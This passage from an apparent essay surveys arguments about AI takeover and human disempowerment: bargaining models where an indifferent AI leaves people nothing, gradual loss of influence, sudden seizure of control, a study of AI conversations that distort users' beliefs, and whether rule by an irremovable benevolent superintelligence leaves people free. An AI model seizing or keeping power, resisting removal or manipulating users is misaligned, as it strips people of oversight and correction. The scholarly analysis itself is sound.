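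An agent that already has access to something powerful may not need to discover anything. Luuk mentions rulers of ordinary ability who inherited an autocratic state and did enormous harm with it. A superintelligence that already ran the power grid would be in a similar position.

He presents the simulation as an illustration, and it leaves out competition between developers and the way one discovery can make the next easier. It still gives a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence could transform the physical world in a week. It is much weaker evidence that people would stay in charge, since a country that made discoveries five times as fast as its neighbours for thirty years would probably dominate them.

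### Bargaining, property and law

People have several protections that gorillas lack. Besides the builder's advantage, they can offer a superintelligence their work, while a gorilla has nothing to offer a logging company in return for leaving its forest alone. People also own almost everything a superintelligence might need, and they have laws.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, asks how long such protections would last. In his model, humans and AI divide a fixed stock of resources, and to begin with the AI doesn't care about humans at all. Let *x* be the share of resources people need to be as well off as they were before AI. Let *θ* be the share of its full output that the AI could produce without people. Let *γ* be the damage people could do to the AI if cooperation broke down, again as a share of its full output. In a simplified form, the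 AI would accept an agreement that leaves people better off than before only if:

*x* < (1 − *θ*) + *γ*

The first term on the right is what the AI gains from people's cooperation, and the second is what it avoids by not fighting them. Suppose people need 20% of the resources. If the AI could produce 70% of its output without them, their cooperation would be worth 30%, and an agreement would be possible. If it could produce 90%, their cooperation would be worth only 10%, and the AI would refuse. If people could also do damage worth 15%, the total would be 25% and an agreement would be possible again, although the AI would now do better in a world without people.

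Economic growth reduces the share of resources needed to satisfy people. If AI made resources fifty times as productive in human hands, *x* would fall to 2% in Mohseni's model, and an agreement would be possible until the AI could do 98% of its work alone. But once the AI needs nothing from people and has nothing to fear from them, the right-hand side is zero, and an AI that doesn't care about people has no reason to leave them anything.

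Even when a good agreement is possible, people may not get it. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed, and for people this could be less than they had before AI. An AI could leave them worse off without attacking anyone, by outbidding them for land and electricity.

People would also be competing with one another. If an AI company could hire technicians in any of ten countries, each country would have to undercut the others, and none would gain much from the AI's need for technicians. Mohseni concludes that the leverage belongs to whoever controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as advanced chips. The owners of chip factories could therefore stay protected long after everyone else had lost their leverage.

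The economist Robin Hanson, whose view Mohseni discusses, hopes that people could retire on the income from what they own, under laws that humans and AI both accept. History gives some reason for caution. In 1868 the United States signed a treaty that reserved the Black Hills for the Sioux. Prospectors found gold there a few years later, and Congress took the land in 1877. The Sioux could bargain, owned the land under the treaty and were as intelligent as the people who took it, but they couldn't enforce the agreement. The law still had some value, since in 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million in compensation, but the Sioux refused the money because they wanted the land.

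If a superintelligence were much stronger than any human police force, other AI systems would have to enforce the law against it. Mohseni finds that this could work as long as selfish systems don't become too common. Suppose well-behaved systems leave people a fifth of the resources, while selfish systems keep everything but can expect to lose half of it to penalties when all the monitors are honest. Selfish systems then die out if they make up less than 60% of the population. Above 60%, too many of the monitors are selfish, and the selfish systems take over.

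A few very unequal partners in nature stay together, and Mohseni argues that they do so on the stronger partner's terms or because the stronger still needs the weaker. A single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria, the structures that supply energy in most complex cells, after it acquired another way to do an essential job. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960 as tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, although nobody was hostile to the horses.

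These results depend on Mohseni's assumption that AI will need people less and less. He doesn't prove it, and he accepts that new tasks for people might keep appearing. For now AI depends heavily on people to build chip factories, run power stations and repair both. He recommends tracking this dependence as well as AI's abilities, which is useful because an AI could become superhuman at mathematics long before it could run a copper mine.

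### Powerful AI without powerless people

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, assumes that AI systems will gain a great deal of power and asks whether people must lose theirs. He distinguishes power-to, the ability to do things, from power-over, the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't. One person can gain power-to without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and influential, and her patients can do more as well. But when someone gains power-over, someone else becomes subject to it. The usual argument is that AI will seek power because money and technology help with almost any goal. That argument is about power-to, so it doesn't directly show that AI will have power over people.

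Bales also distinguishes three kinds of loss. People suffer domination if AI has illegitimate power over them, incapacitation if they can no longer build good lives for themselves, and disenfranchisement if they no longer influence the direction of civilisation. People can suffer one of these without the others. In one of his scenarios, people keep most of the Earth and flourish there, but AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy, so people have no say in most of what civilisation does.

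An AI could want power over people so that it can use their labour or stop them from interfering. Bales notes that both reasons apply only in what he calls a Goldilocks zone, where the AI is strong enough to control people but weak enough to need or fear them. Even then, it might prefer trade to force, as countries often do, because war is risky and people might have other AI systems on their side.

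The history of gorillas suggests that leaving this zone isn't necessarily safe. People have little use for gorilla labour and little to fear from gorillas, yet they have cleared gorillas' forests for farms and mines because they wanted the land. Bales allows that an AI that takes resources can similarly leave people without what they need, even if it has no interest in controlling them. He thinks this is most likely if AI systems have goals so large that no amount of resources is enough, but he considers the arguments for expecting such goals speculative and the question unsettled.

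However, farmers without unlimited ambitions can together clear a gorilla's forest, even if each wants only a field. Bales mentions that many AI systems with modest goals could have a similar combined effect, but he leaves that possibility for other work.

### Losing influence by degrees

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a scenario they call gradual disempowerment. As AI replaces people in one role after another, they lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture, even if no AI rebels or seizes power.

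The argument starts from the idea that these institutions serve people partly because of laws and good intentions, and partly because they need people. A company needs workers who might leave and customers with money to spend. A government needs taxpayers, and officials and soldiers who might refuse an order. A film studio needs an audience. If an institution neglects the people it needs, they can withhold something important to it.

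Suppose a government gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages. If it treats workers so badly that they strike or emigrate, it soon runs short of money. Thirty years later, AI does most of the work, and the revenue comes from a few companies that own data centres. The government now depends on those data centres and loses almost no money when workers strike. AI also handles benefit claims and guards public buildings, so fewer officials are in a position to refuse an order. The government might go on treating people well, but it has lost one of its strongest reasons to do so.

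Each loss of control makes the next more likely. Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying for rules that favour it, and people who get their news and companionship from AI may not object. Alignment in the usual sense wouldn't stop this, because every system could be doing what its owner asked.

Oil-rich countries are a partial precedent. Some of their governments get their revenue from oil instead of taxes and answer to their citizens less than they otherwise might. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Institutions built beforehand can therefore last and help keep a government answerable even after it needs its citizens less.

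In response to the worry about gradual disempowerment, *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that people will still be able to vote for representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can redistribute money to those who lose their jobs. It offers pensioners as an encouraging example, since most of them no longer work but governments in many democracies treat them generously, partly because they vote.

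The essay *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* replies that such answers look at one institution at a time. States can regulate economies and culture can influence states, but all three would rely less on people at the same time, so each would have to do more with less support. The same reply applies to pensioners, who are safe partly because younger people count the votes, staff the courts and expect to be old one day. If nobody's work mattered, everyone would be in the pensioners' position, with no younger workers to protect them.

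### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that this would happen so quietly. He argues that gradual scenarios treat technology as the main cause of events and leave out conflict. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes a problem worse but omit feedback that limits it, such as protests, strikes and new laws. People also react to what they expect. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, people who expect AI to take away their influence may fight over this long before it happens. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a social singularity.

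Events in 2026 partly support Jedlička. Sanders and Casar planned a ban on superintelligence before anyone had built one, which suggests that society has noticed the danger. But resistance doesn't always change the outcome. Weavers in England broke machines in the 1810s, and the textile industry mechanised anyway. Jedlička's argument makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but it doesn't show that people would win the conflict. Strikes, for example, would put little pressure on companies that no longer needed the strikers.

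There is little direct evidence about whole societies, but researchers have begun to study individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases in which the AI might lead someone to believe something false, adopt a value judgement that wasn't their own or act against their values. The most common severe problem, a risk of seriously distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. Some users asked Claude to write their romantic messages in full and tell them when to send them. A few who sent such messages later said things like "it wasn't me" and regretted sending them.

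Among conversations with user feedback, the share with a moderate or severe risk seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the kind of people who send feedback may have changed. The researchers also found that users gave the conversations with these risks a thumbs-up more often than average. As with sycophancy, a company that trained only on such approval could unintentionally make the problem worse.

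The study measured a risk in single conversations, so it can't show whether governments or markets are becoming less responsive to people. Two of its four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had worked on the paper about gradual disempowerment. The low rates it found are mildly reassuring about how most people use AI today, but they are weak evidence about a future in which people have no jobs.

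### Forgetting how

A person can keep every formal power over a system and still lose the knowledge needed to use those powers. But losing a skill isn't always disempowering, as Sharma and colleagues point out. A sailor who uses satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars still reaches her destination.

That is right for one sailor on an ordinary day, but not for a whole fleet. The US Naval Academy dropped its training in celestial navigation and brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable the satellites. Instructors could still teach the subject, and there were books about it. The Inuit who lost their kayaks had neither and had to wait for visitors.

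If Henrich is right about what made humans dominant, this kind of loss is especially serious, because delegation would erode the shared knowledge that gave people their position, even if every individual stayed as clever as before. Each decision to delegate may still be sensible. A hospital that uses AI to read scans may save lives, but its radiologists may slowly get worse at reading them. The hospital could have them read some scans unaided to maintain their skills, but it would have to pay for their time and might get worse results on those scans. A competitor that skipped this practice would look better as long as its AI kept working.

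### Three other routes

A sudden takeover would give people much less time to respond. Luuk lists four conditions that must all hold: a superintelligence must exist, have the knowledge it needs or get it quickly, turn that knowledge into control quickly, and use the control to do harm. In his model, getting the knowledge and turning it into control look slow wherever they need physical experiments or approval from several people. They look much faster if the system works through software or if people have already given it the controls. Gradual disempowerment could supply those controls, leaving little for an AI to seize in a society that had already handed AI its power grid, banks and army. The two routes may therefore not be alternatives.

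In both routes humanity as a whole loses influence. That influence could instead pass to a few people, which is the danger Kokotajlo sees in AI that reliably obeys its makers. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) raises the same worry and considers it plausible that nobody can be trusted with so much power. Past dictators needed thousands of people to carry out their orders, and some fell when soldiers refused to fire on a crowd. An army of obedient machines would remove that check. Mohseni similarly concludes from his model that if AI remains a tool, the other party in the bargain is whoever owns it, and everyone else depends on how much the owners care about them.

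Rule by a few people leaves some hope that the other routes might not. The rulers would be human, with relatives and perhaps a conscience, and they might quarrel or die. But a ruler's death would matter less if the AI kept following his instructions and nobody could contest them.

People might also hand over power deliberately, because they think an AI would govern better. Delegating power does not by itself mean losing control. Parliaments, for example, let central banks set interest rates but can change the law if they dislike the results. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. They could still be numerous and prosperous. By that standard, a ten-year handover is ordinary delegation if people could really end it, and permanent disempowerment if they couldn't. Even if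 people voted for a permanent handover, their grandchildren would live under it without having had a choice.

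## Whether people would be free under a benevolent superintelligence

Suppose that people hand power to a superintelligence and it goes as well as anyone could hope. The system has the aims its makers intended, including human flourishing. It has ended most disease and poverty, and it leaves nearly all everyday decisions to people. It could overrule anyone about anything, but it rarely does. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, as saying that if we were lucky, intelligent machines might "decide to keep us as pets". Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak welcomed the idea in 2015 and said that people want to be the family pet.

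The philosopher Morgan Luck (2024) argues in *Freedom, AI and God* that if life under even a kind superintelligence would be bad, people have a reason not to build one, however confident its makers are, provided the alternatives aren't worse. Luck compares this to air travel, where people board planes because the best outcome, a safe arrival, is good and a crash is very unlikely. If the best outcome were a hijacking in which everyone walked free after a few traumatic days, people could decide to stay at home without looking up the odds of a crash.

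### A master who never interferes

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that rule by a benevolent superintelligence would be bad because people would not be free. He relied on a theory that Philip Pettit developed from the republican tradition in political thought, which is unrelated to the US Republican Party.

On a more familiar view, people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with them. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, describes two people whom this view seems wrong to count as free. One is a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him but could at any moment. The other is someone who constantly praises a bad-tempered spouse to keep the peace. Nobody interferes with either of them, but both have to arrange their lives around another person's mood.

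Pettit calls their situation domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could make. Interference is arbitrary if the people subject to it don't control it, even if it is neither random nor unkind. If an alcoholic asks a friend to lock his drinks cupboard and can get the key back, she isn't dominating him. She would be if she decided for herself what was good for him and he could do nothing about it, even if he drank less as a result.

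Luck sets out Sparrow's argument in roughly these steps:

1. People should want to be free.
2. Freedom requires that nothing dominates them, so they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. Anything that could interfere arbitrarily in their choices would dominate them.
4. A superintelligence could do so even if it were friendly.
5. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

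Someone who thinks of freedom as non-interference will reject the second step. On that view, freedom depends on how likely interference is. If there is one chance in a billion that the superintelligence would ever stop a nurse from changing jobs, her freedom to change jobs is almost complete. Sparrow would answer that she can still change jobs only with the superintelligence's permission. The two sides could agree about everything the superintelligence will ever do and still disagree about whether the nurse is free.

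Most objections to Sparrow concern the fourth step. A friendly system might interfere only in people's interests, but Sparrow replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. The system might instead ask people what they want and carry out their decisions. Sparrow compares this to a government, which must fear its citizens as well as listen to them, because their ability to overthrow it is the ultimate check on its power. People could not overthrow a superintelligence. Its makers might also design it so that it could never want to act against humanity. Sparrow doubts that they could do this, or that something with such limits on its desires would count as an agent.

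Sparrow also uses Pettit's test of whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Citizens of a republic can do this even if some are much richer than others. Sparrow thinks people under a superintelligence would always have a reason to please it, as dogs please the people who feed them.

### The comparison with God

Luck replies that the same argument would show that we should not want God to exist. He defines God minimally, as a being at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as a friendly superintelligence. Such a God could interfere in anybody's choices, and nobody could overthrow him or look him in the eye as an equal. God also cannot want to do evil, just as most of us could not form a real desire to torture a child for fun, but people don't usually conclude that God isn't an agent. So anyone who would welcome such a God has to reject one of Sparrow's premises.

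Luck rejects the first, at least as it stands. He imagines a future in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might one day threaten it. A superintelligence that could never act against human interests would let the attack go ahead, while one that could would stop it. The superintelligence that can intervene dominates people, but Luck thinks that future is better all things considered. He concludes that people should want to be "optimally free", which means as free as possible while something with the right motives can still stop them when it should. Parents have a similar power over their children, and few people want to abolish it.

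In his reply, Luck accepts that people would be less free under a friendly superintelligence, and disputes only that this must be bad. The University of Cambridge's *Living with artificial intelligence* similarly argues that morally better machines might take away people's freedom to favour their own tribes, and that losing the freedom to do wrong isn't always bad.

The comparison with God won't persuade everyone. The writer Christopher Hitchens called himself an antitheist because he thought it would be dreadful to live under a permanent, all-seeing ruler, so he could accept Sparrow's argument without embarrassment. More importantly, the comparison treats God as good by definition, whereas people would have to judge from a superintelligence's training and behaviour whether it was good. Luck isn't confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of agent.

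The alien example also justifies less power than the superintelligence has. Preventing a massacre doesn't require the power to decide where somebody lives or what her children learn. Parents' power is limited too, because courts can remove a child from a cruel home and because children grow up. Luck acknowledges that children are vulnerable in ways adults are not, and he doesn't argue that humanity is too immature to govern itself.

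One can also reply to Sparrow while accepting Pettit's idea of freedom. People already dominate one another, as when an employer keeps a live-in maid's passport and could have her deported. If a superintelligence took power and gave the passport back, she would escape a master who controlled her every day but become subject to one that might never notice her. Pettit holds that domination comes in degrees, so she could be freer overall. As Luck points out, Pettit even wondered whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain the republic he described. Sparrow could reply that an ordinary labour inspectorate could end the employer's power, so there is no need for a ruler nobody can remove. Many countries, however, have never managed to create a good inspectorate.

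### Why we trust pilots

People often hand control to experts without feeling less free. Plato compared politics to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm, though none of them has learned to steer. *It's not democracy Vs epistocracy* quotes his description of the true pilot, who has to study the seasons, the sky, the stars and the winds. A *New Yorker* cartoon by Will McPhail sets a similar scene on an airliner, where a passenger asks the others to let him fly the plane. If a superintelligence could run an economy far better than people can, voting on how to run it may seem as foolish as voting on how to land a plane.

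Interfluidity (2024) agrees that the public shouldn't fly the plane, but says that the pilot has to take it where the passengers paid to go. It says a vote would be "absolutely the right thing to do" if the plane had to divert to a final destination and the passengers couldn't rebook. In a discussion of Equality by Lot's *The false choice* (2017), one reader objects that passengers can only buy tickets to places the airline serves. Voters are similarly limited to the parties on offer, and humanity would be even more limited if a few companies decided what kinds of superintelligence to offer.

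Passengers also trust the pilot for reasons that have little to do with her skill. She can lose her licence, a co-pilot watches her, and investigators will listen to the recordings if something goes wrong. A serious enough mistake would kill her too, and everyone gets off after three hours. These protections can partly substitute for one another. A patient under anaesthetic can't object to anything the surgeon does, but the operation ends, and then he can complain. Passengers who had to spend their whole lives on a ship might still be free if they could replace the captain. If they could neither leave nor replace her, she would not be their employee, however skilled she was.

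A ruling superintelligence would be in the position of that captain, unless people kept the means to dismiss it or to live without it. The comparison supports using AI to carry out decisions, and even delegating large ones for a limited time, but it doesn't support permanent rule. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* lists the objection that people don't generally lose power by owning software that far outperforms them, even when it makes many "decisions" on their behalf. That fairly describes a route planner, whose owner chooses the destination and can delete the software. The philosopher Daniel Dennett was more worried about ordinary software, and warned against "prematurely putting civilization on auto-pilot" through steps that each make good sense at the time.

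### Knowing better and giving orders

The pilot comparison assumes that somebody who knows better should be in charge. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Tony Rost, who directs an organisation that studies how to govern advanced AI, discusses two philosophers who dispute this. David Estlund calls the assumption the expert/boss fallacy. A dietitian may know what a man should eat, but that doesn't give her the right to come into his kitchen and throw away the butter. She would also need something else, such as his agreement.

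Estlund's argument requires citizens to judge whether the ruler's claim to command them rests on grounds they could reasonably accept, but not whether each policy is correct. A superintelligence could be right about every policy and still lack such grounds.

Estlund warns in a separate paper that democrats can't ignore expertise. Some democrats say people simply have a claim against others ruling over them as unequals. He compares this to the objection to paternalism, and argues that such accounts still have to deal with the possibility that somebody knows better. Most people who dislike paternalism would still grab a stranger who was about to step onto a bridge that had collapsed in the night. If a superintelligence could see many such dangers that nobody else could, the claim to equal power would have to outweigh a lot of preventable harm.

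The political scientist Robert Dahl defended democracy against rule by experts on other grounds. Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, sets out three of Dahl's arguments: ordinary people are as competent about moral questions as any elite, an elite that did know the moral truth would not act on it unless the people controlled it, and only the people can say who the elite is. Shaveko rejects all three and thinks governing requires virtues and abilities that some people have more of than others. The first two arguments might not apply to a benevolent superintelligence, since it could be wiser than any voter and wouldn't be tempted by money or status. The third is harder to answer, because somebody would have to certify that the system was wise and benevolent. If people can't judge that, they would have to take the word of its makers or of the system itself.

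Joseph Raz's service conception of authority is more favourable to expert rule. On his view, an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people act on reasons they already have. Suppose a villager wants to get her children to school alive, and the road crosses a slope where avalanches occur. Her own judgement about whether it is safe is right on 80% of days, while the local avalanche service is right on 98%. When the service closes the road, she should obey even if she doesn't understand snow physics, because she will act on her own reasons more reliably than if she decided for herself.

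She does need to be able to check the service's record, which she can do by seeing whether it snows when the service said it would. Rost argues that this would be much harder with a superintelligence. If it ran the economy for thirty years, nobody would know how people would have fared without it, and it could anticipate and shape the statistics people used to judge it. Raz also excluded matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. A superintelligence might pick better husbands than women pick for themselves, but that wouldn't give it authority over whom they marry. How a people governs itself may be partly such a matter.

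### Rost's six-part test

Rost combines these ideas into a six-part test for any proposal to let an AI govern. To keep the test fair, he applies it to a relatively modest proposal, in which a superintelligence gets one limited job, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Human governments keep all their other powers, can suspend or dissolve the AI's role, and have to reauthorise it regularly. He also assumes that the system tries to do its job. He treats all six parts as necessary, so a proposal that fails any one of them is inadequate.

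| Part | What it asks | Result for a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Does it have a defensible right to govern, and not only superior ability? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | Does it have to explain itself, and can anyone penalise it? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |
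| Non-domination | Can people contest and control its power? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government can't handle? | Structural failure that institutions might repair |
| Resilience | Can society carry on if it breaks down? | Structural failure that institutions might repair |

Rost calls a failure structural if it comes from the gap in ability itself, however engineers build the system. Subsidiarity fails because a system that does one job brilliantly will be given others. Legislatures may hand over more work voluntarily, a crisis may push the system beyond its limits, and the boundaries between jobs are vague anyway. Rost thinks precise limits enforced by an independent court might help. Existing limits aren't always encouraging. National parliaments in the European Union can object that a proposed law deals with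 something that should be left to member states, and in 2012 twelve of them did so over a proposal on the right to strike. The European Commission withdrew the proposal, but said this was because it lacked political support.

Rule by a superintelligence is not resilient because everything depends on one system, so Rost suggests using several that check one another. But he sees no comparable fix for the failures of legitimacy and non-domination. A republic can tighten the rules or replace an official who has too much power, but neither remedy is available when the power comes from the gap in ability between the superintelligence and people.

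Rost argues that the checks would fail together, because legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all depend on people's ability to evaluate the system for themselves. A central bank may be hard to understand, but legislators can still see whether inflation is on target, question the governor and appoint somebody else, so a weakness in one check leaves the others working. Suppose a parliament has three checks, and each misses one bad decision in ten. If they fail independently, only one bad decision in a thousand gets past all three. But if every check relies on the same experts, and those experts can't understand one bad decision in ten, then one in ten may get past all three.

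### How wide the gap has to be

This result depends heavily on what Rost calls radical asymmetry, which he defines partly by its effects. A gap is radical when it damages the checks that work with human institutions, so it is hardly surprising that those checks fail when the gap is radical. Rost answers the charge of circularity by pointing out that his test gives mixed results for central banks, criminal courts and the European Commission. Those results show that not everything fails the test, but they don't show that the gap between people and a superintelligence would be radical.

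Rost distinguishes reasoning that is opaque, because people lack the tools to see it, from reasoning that is incomprehensible, because no human mind could follow it. Better tools could fix opacity, and he accepts that if opacity were the whole problem, the failure of legitimacy would become a technical one. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer gives a reason to expect more than opacity. He asks how ants could have aligned humans with ants' interests, and suggests that a superintelligence will have options that people could never have imagined and that fit human concepts badly.

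Unlike ants, though, people can ask questions and learn new concepts. Nobody in 1600 had the concept of a virus, but a ten-year-old today can explain why she washes her hands. Much of a superintelligence's advantage might come from speed and memory. If it read ten million hospital records and found that a common drug damaged the kidneys, each step of its reasoning could be simple enough for people to follow. The gap could therefore be radical in some areas and modest in others, which fits Rost's own suggestion to restrict an AI to areas where people can judge the outcomes.

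Legitimacy depends more on understanding than non-domination does. Voters who don't understand a government's experts can still remove the government, so it doesn't dominate them, even if they sometimes remove a good one by mistake. A ruler that people couldn't remove would dominate them even if they understood every decision it made. Narrowing the gap in understanding between people and a superintelligence would therefore solve only part of the problem.

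### Whether it matters that people made the ruler

A defender of AI rule might say that people would be obeying their own creation, much as citizens obey laws that they or their ancestors made. *Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram 2022) makes the best case for something like this, though it discusses much simpler systems. Pettit says that only an agent can dominate. A speed camera has no will of its own, and a driver can't offend it or win it over. Replacing a traffic officer's discretion with a camera therefore reduces domination, as long as the camera doesn't merely carry out the will of the people who installed it.

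Sparks and Jayaram give the example of a bank whose loan software encodes the bankers' interests. Customers didn't choose the bankers and can't contest the results, so the software leaves them subject to the bankers' will. Automation passes Pettit's test only if citizens have equal influence over the rules through their votes, individuals can contest decisions, and the rules are based on reasons everyone can accept.

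If a superintelligence had no will of its own and simply did what its makers had specified, they would be the masters, and it would matter a great deal who they were and who had chosen them. If it had a will of its own, people would be subject to that will whoever had made it, just as prisoners are no freer for having built their own prison. It might make a difference whether people agreed to the arrangement and whether they can end it.

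A superintelligence holds power on voters' terms, as in ordinary delegation, if its mandate is temporary and they have both the legal right and the technical means to end it. Even then, a majority could keep renewing a mandate that harmed a minority. If a superintelligence that ran a country's hospitals closed the rural ones to improve the urban ones, and four fifths of voters lived in cities, rural voters would lose every vote. They would need a way to challenge particular decisions before a body independent of the system.

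An irrevocable mandate is different, even if everybody agrees to it. In 1660, after a disastrous war with Sweden, an assembly of the Danish estates made the crown hereditary, and within months the king had absolute power. The nobles agreed partly under pressure, but suppose everyone had agreed gladly. On Pettit's view, they would have stopped being free as soon as they could no longer withdraw their consent, because domination depends on the power the king has now, not on how he got it. John Stuart Mill argued similarly that a person can't use his freedom to sell himself into slavery, since he would be giving up the freedom that justified letting him choose.

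Unlike the founders, Danes born in 1700 had no choice about absolute monarchy, which lasted until 1848. Thomas Jefferson thought that no generation had the right to bind the next. In a letter to James Madison in 1789, he used mortality tables to calculate that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He concluded that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. By this reckoning, most of the adults who had agreed to give a superintelligence irrevocable power would be dead within two decades, and all of them within about a century, unless the system had cured ageing.

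Madison answered that laws that kept expiring would cause chaos, and that the living owe something to the dead for the improvements they inherit. Every generation does inherit institutions it didn't choose, and Germany's constitution even forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. But that rule prevents a majority from taking away later citizens' power to govern themselves, whereas an irrevocable grant of power to a superintelligence would take it away. Madison's point about inherited improvements is stronger. People born into a world without cancer would owe their ancestors gratitude for the cure, but they wouldn't owe obedience to the system that found it.

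Later generations might also be content. They would have grown up under the superintelligence, perhaps in schools it designed, and nearly all of them might say they approved of it. But their approval would give them control only if its rule would end when they stopped approving.

Finally, suppose a company builds a superintelligence that takes power without anyone's consent and governs kindly. The superintelligence has wronged the people alive at the time, and perhaps the company has too. But suppose two girls are born a hundred years later, one under this system and the other under an identical system that her great-great-grandparents voted for. They have the same comforts and the same schools, and neither can change her ruler. The second girl seems no freer than the first, because her ancestors' vote gives her no more say in what the system does.

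A lack of consent at the start doesn't always make an arrangement wrong either. Rost describes a theory of government as a fiduciary, someone who must act in another's interest, as a guardian does for an orphan. The orphan doesn't choose the guardian, but the guardian must serve the child and the arrangement must remain revocable. If the superintelligence that seized power later gave people a real ability to dismiss it, they would be freer than the founders' descendants under the irrevocable grant. So human authorship affects whom people can blame and whether the ruler ever had a right to rule, but people's freedom depends much more on whether they can still remove the ruler.

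### What a good ruler would do

A benevolent superintelligence would have to decide what is good for people. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that AI should aim at humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". Roughly, this is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, to the extent that their wishes then agreed. The proposal avoids making today's opinions permanent. If a superintelligence had been built on the moral views of 1700, it might still be protecting slavery.

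But nobody can say in advance what the extrapolation would produce, so it would be hard to tell whether a superintelligence had carried it out faithfully. The people living under the superintelligence would also still have their actual opinions. If it closed the churches because a wiser humanity would have lost interest in them, a believer would have no way to object that it had misrepresented her wiser self.

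On reflection, people may well want to run their own affairs. Most parents who could hand their children to a perfect nanny would still want to do the raising, even knowing that they would make mistakes. If humanity felt the same way about its future, a superintelligence that served humanity's wishes would not want to rule for long. It might cure diseases, stop wars and then try to give its power back.

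Giving power back is harder than declining to use it. In March 1848, as a crowd marched to the palace in Copenhagen, King Frederick VII agreed to give up absolute rule, and a constitution followed the next year. He was one man, and he couldn't easily have changed his mind once a parliament controlled taxation. A superintelligence that gave up power could take it back the next day. To leave people free in Pettit's sense, it would have to give them something it couldn't take away, such as control of the computers it runs on and enough knowledge to keep the power stations working without it. It could still advise people, but they would be able to ignore its advice.

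## Human worth and purpose, and the idea of AI as humanity's descendants

Even if people kept all their freedom alongside a superintelligence, they would no longer be the most intelligent beings on Earth. Turing thought this alone would humble the species. Some people fear a greater loss, because they think less intelligent beings matter less or because they can't see what people would do all day if machines did everything better.

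### Intelligence and moral standing

In 1809 Thomas Jefferson wrote to Henri Grégoire, a French churchman who had sent him a book about the achievements of Black writers. Jefferson replied that their talent, whatever its degree, was "no measure of their rights", since Isaac Newton's superior understanding had not made him "lord of the person or property of others". Jefferson, who owned slaves, did not live by this principle, but few people now dispute it. Hospitals don't test patients' intelligence to decide whom to treat first, and murder is the same crime whether the victim is a slow learner or a physicist. Chesterman notes that the law recognises people as natural persons simply because they are human.

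A person doesn't lose any rights when a more intelligent neighbour moves in. If differences in intelligence among people don't change how much each person matters, the arrival of a more intelligent machine shouldn't change it either.

The principle is harder to defend when we compare people with animals. Most people think a human life matters far more than a pig's, and they often explain this by pointing to human abilities, such as reasoning about right and wrong. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls reconciled this explanation with equality among people by comparing moral equality to being inside a circle. Some points are nearer the centre than others, but all are equally inside. Anyone with a minimal capacity for moral reasoning would likewise have full moral standing, and greater ability would not add to it.

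Critics ask why the minimum should matter so much if differences above it don't matter at all. Newborn babies and people with severe cognitive disabilities may also fall below it. Some philosophers avoid that result by basing standing on the ability to feel pleasure and pain, which includes babies but gives pigs a much stronger claim than most people accept. On either account, a person's standing depends on her own abilities, which she would still have if a superintelligence existed.

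### Beings that might count for more

Even if all people have equal moral status, something else might have a higher status. Philosophers debating human enhancement called such beings "post-persons". In 2009, Allen Buchanan doubted that they could exist. He thought of personhood as a threshold. Someone who can give reasons, respond to other people's reasons and answer for what she does is a person, and doing this better doesn't make her more of a person. He also found it hard to say what a higher status would consist of.

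Jeff McMahan argued the same year that the possibility is harder to dismiss. Most people think killing a person is much worse than killing a dog, and they explain the difference by the person's higher mental capacities. If another being's capacities exceeded ours as much as ours exceed a dog's, the same explanation would seem to place that being above us.

In 2013 Nicholas Agar, who made the comparison with contraception, argued that there is no good reason to assume that persons have the highest possible moral status. Stones have none, animals that can feel have some, and persons have more. People might be unable to describe the next level, just as a dog can't understand what makes a person special. Agar concluded that creating post-persons, beings with this higher status, would be wrong because it could then be permissible to sacrifice people for the post-persons' benefit, just as many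 people think researchers are justified in killing mice to test cancer drugs.

The three cases in Agar's series are weak evidence for a fourth. The step from dogs to people also brought new abilities that seem morally important, such as planning a life and objecting to unfair treatment. But a superintelligence that designed better batteries would have more of an ability people already have. Agar can answer that we would fail to notice a new kind of ability, but nobody could check this, and it would support any number of further levels.

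On Buchanan's view, one person and one superintelligence count equally, provided the superintelligence is a person at all. If Agar is right, people could lose some of their protection against being used for others' benefit. Even if Buchanan is right, equal status wouldn't protect people from a superintelligence that agreed with Agar.

### Digital minds with stronger claims

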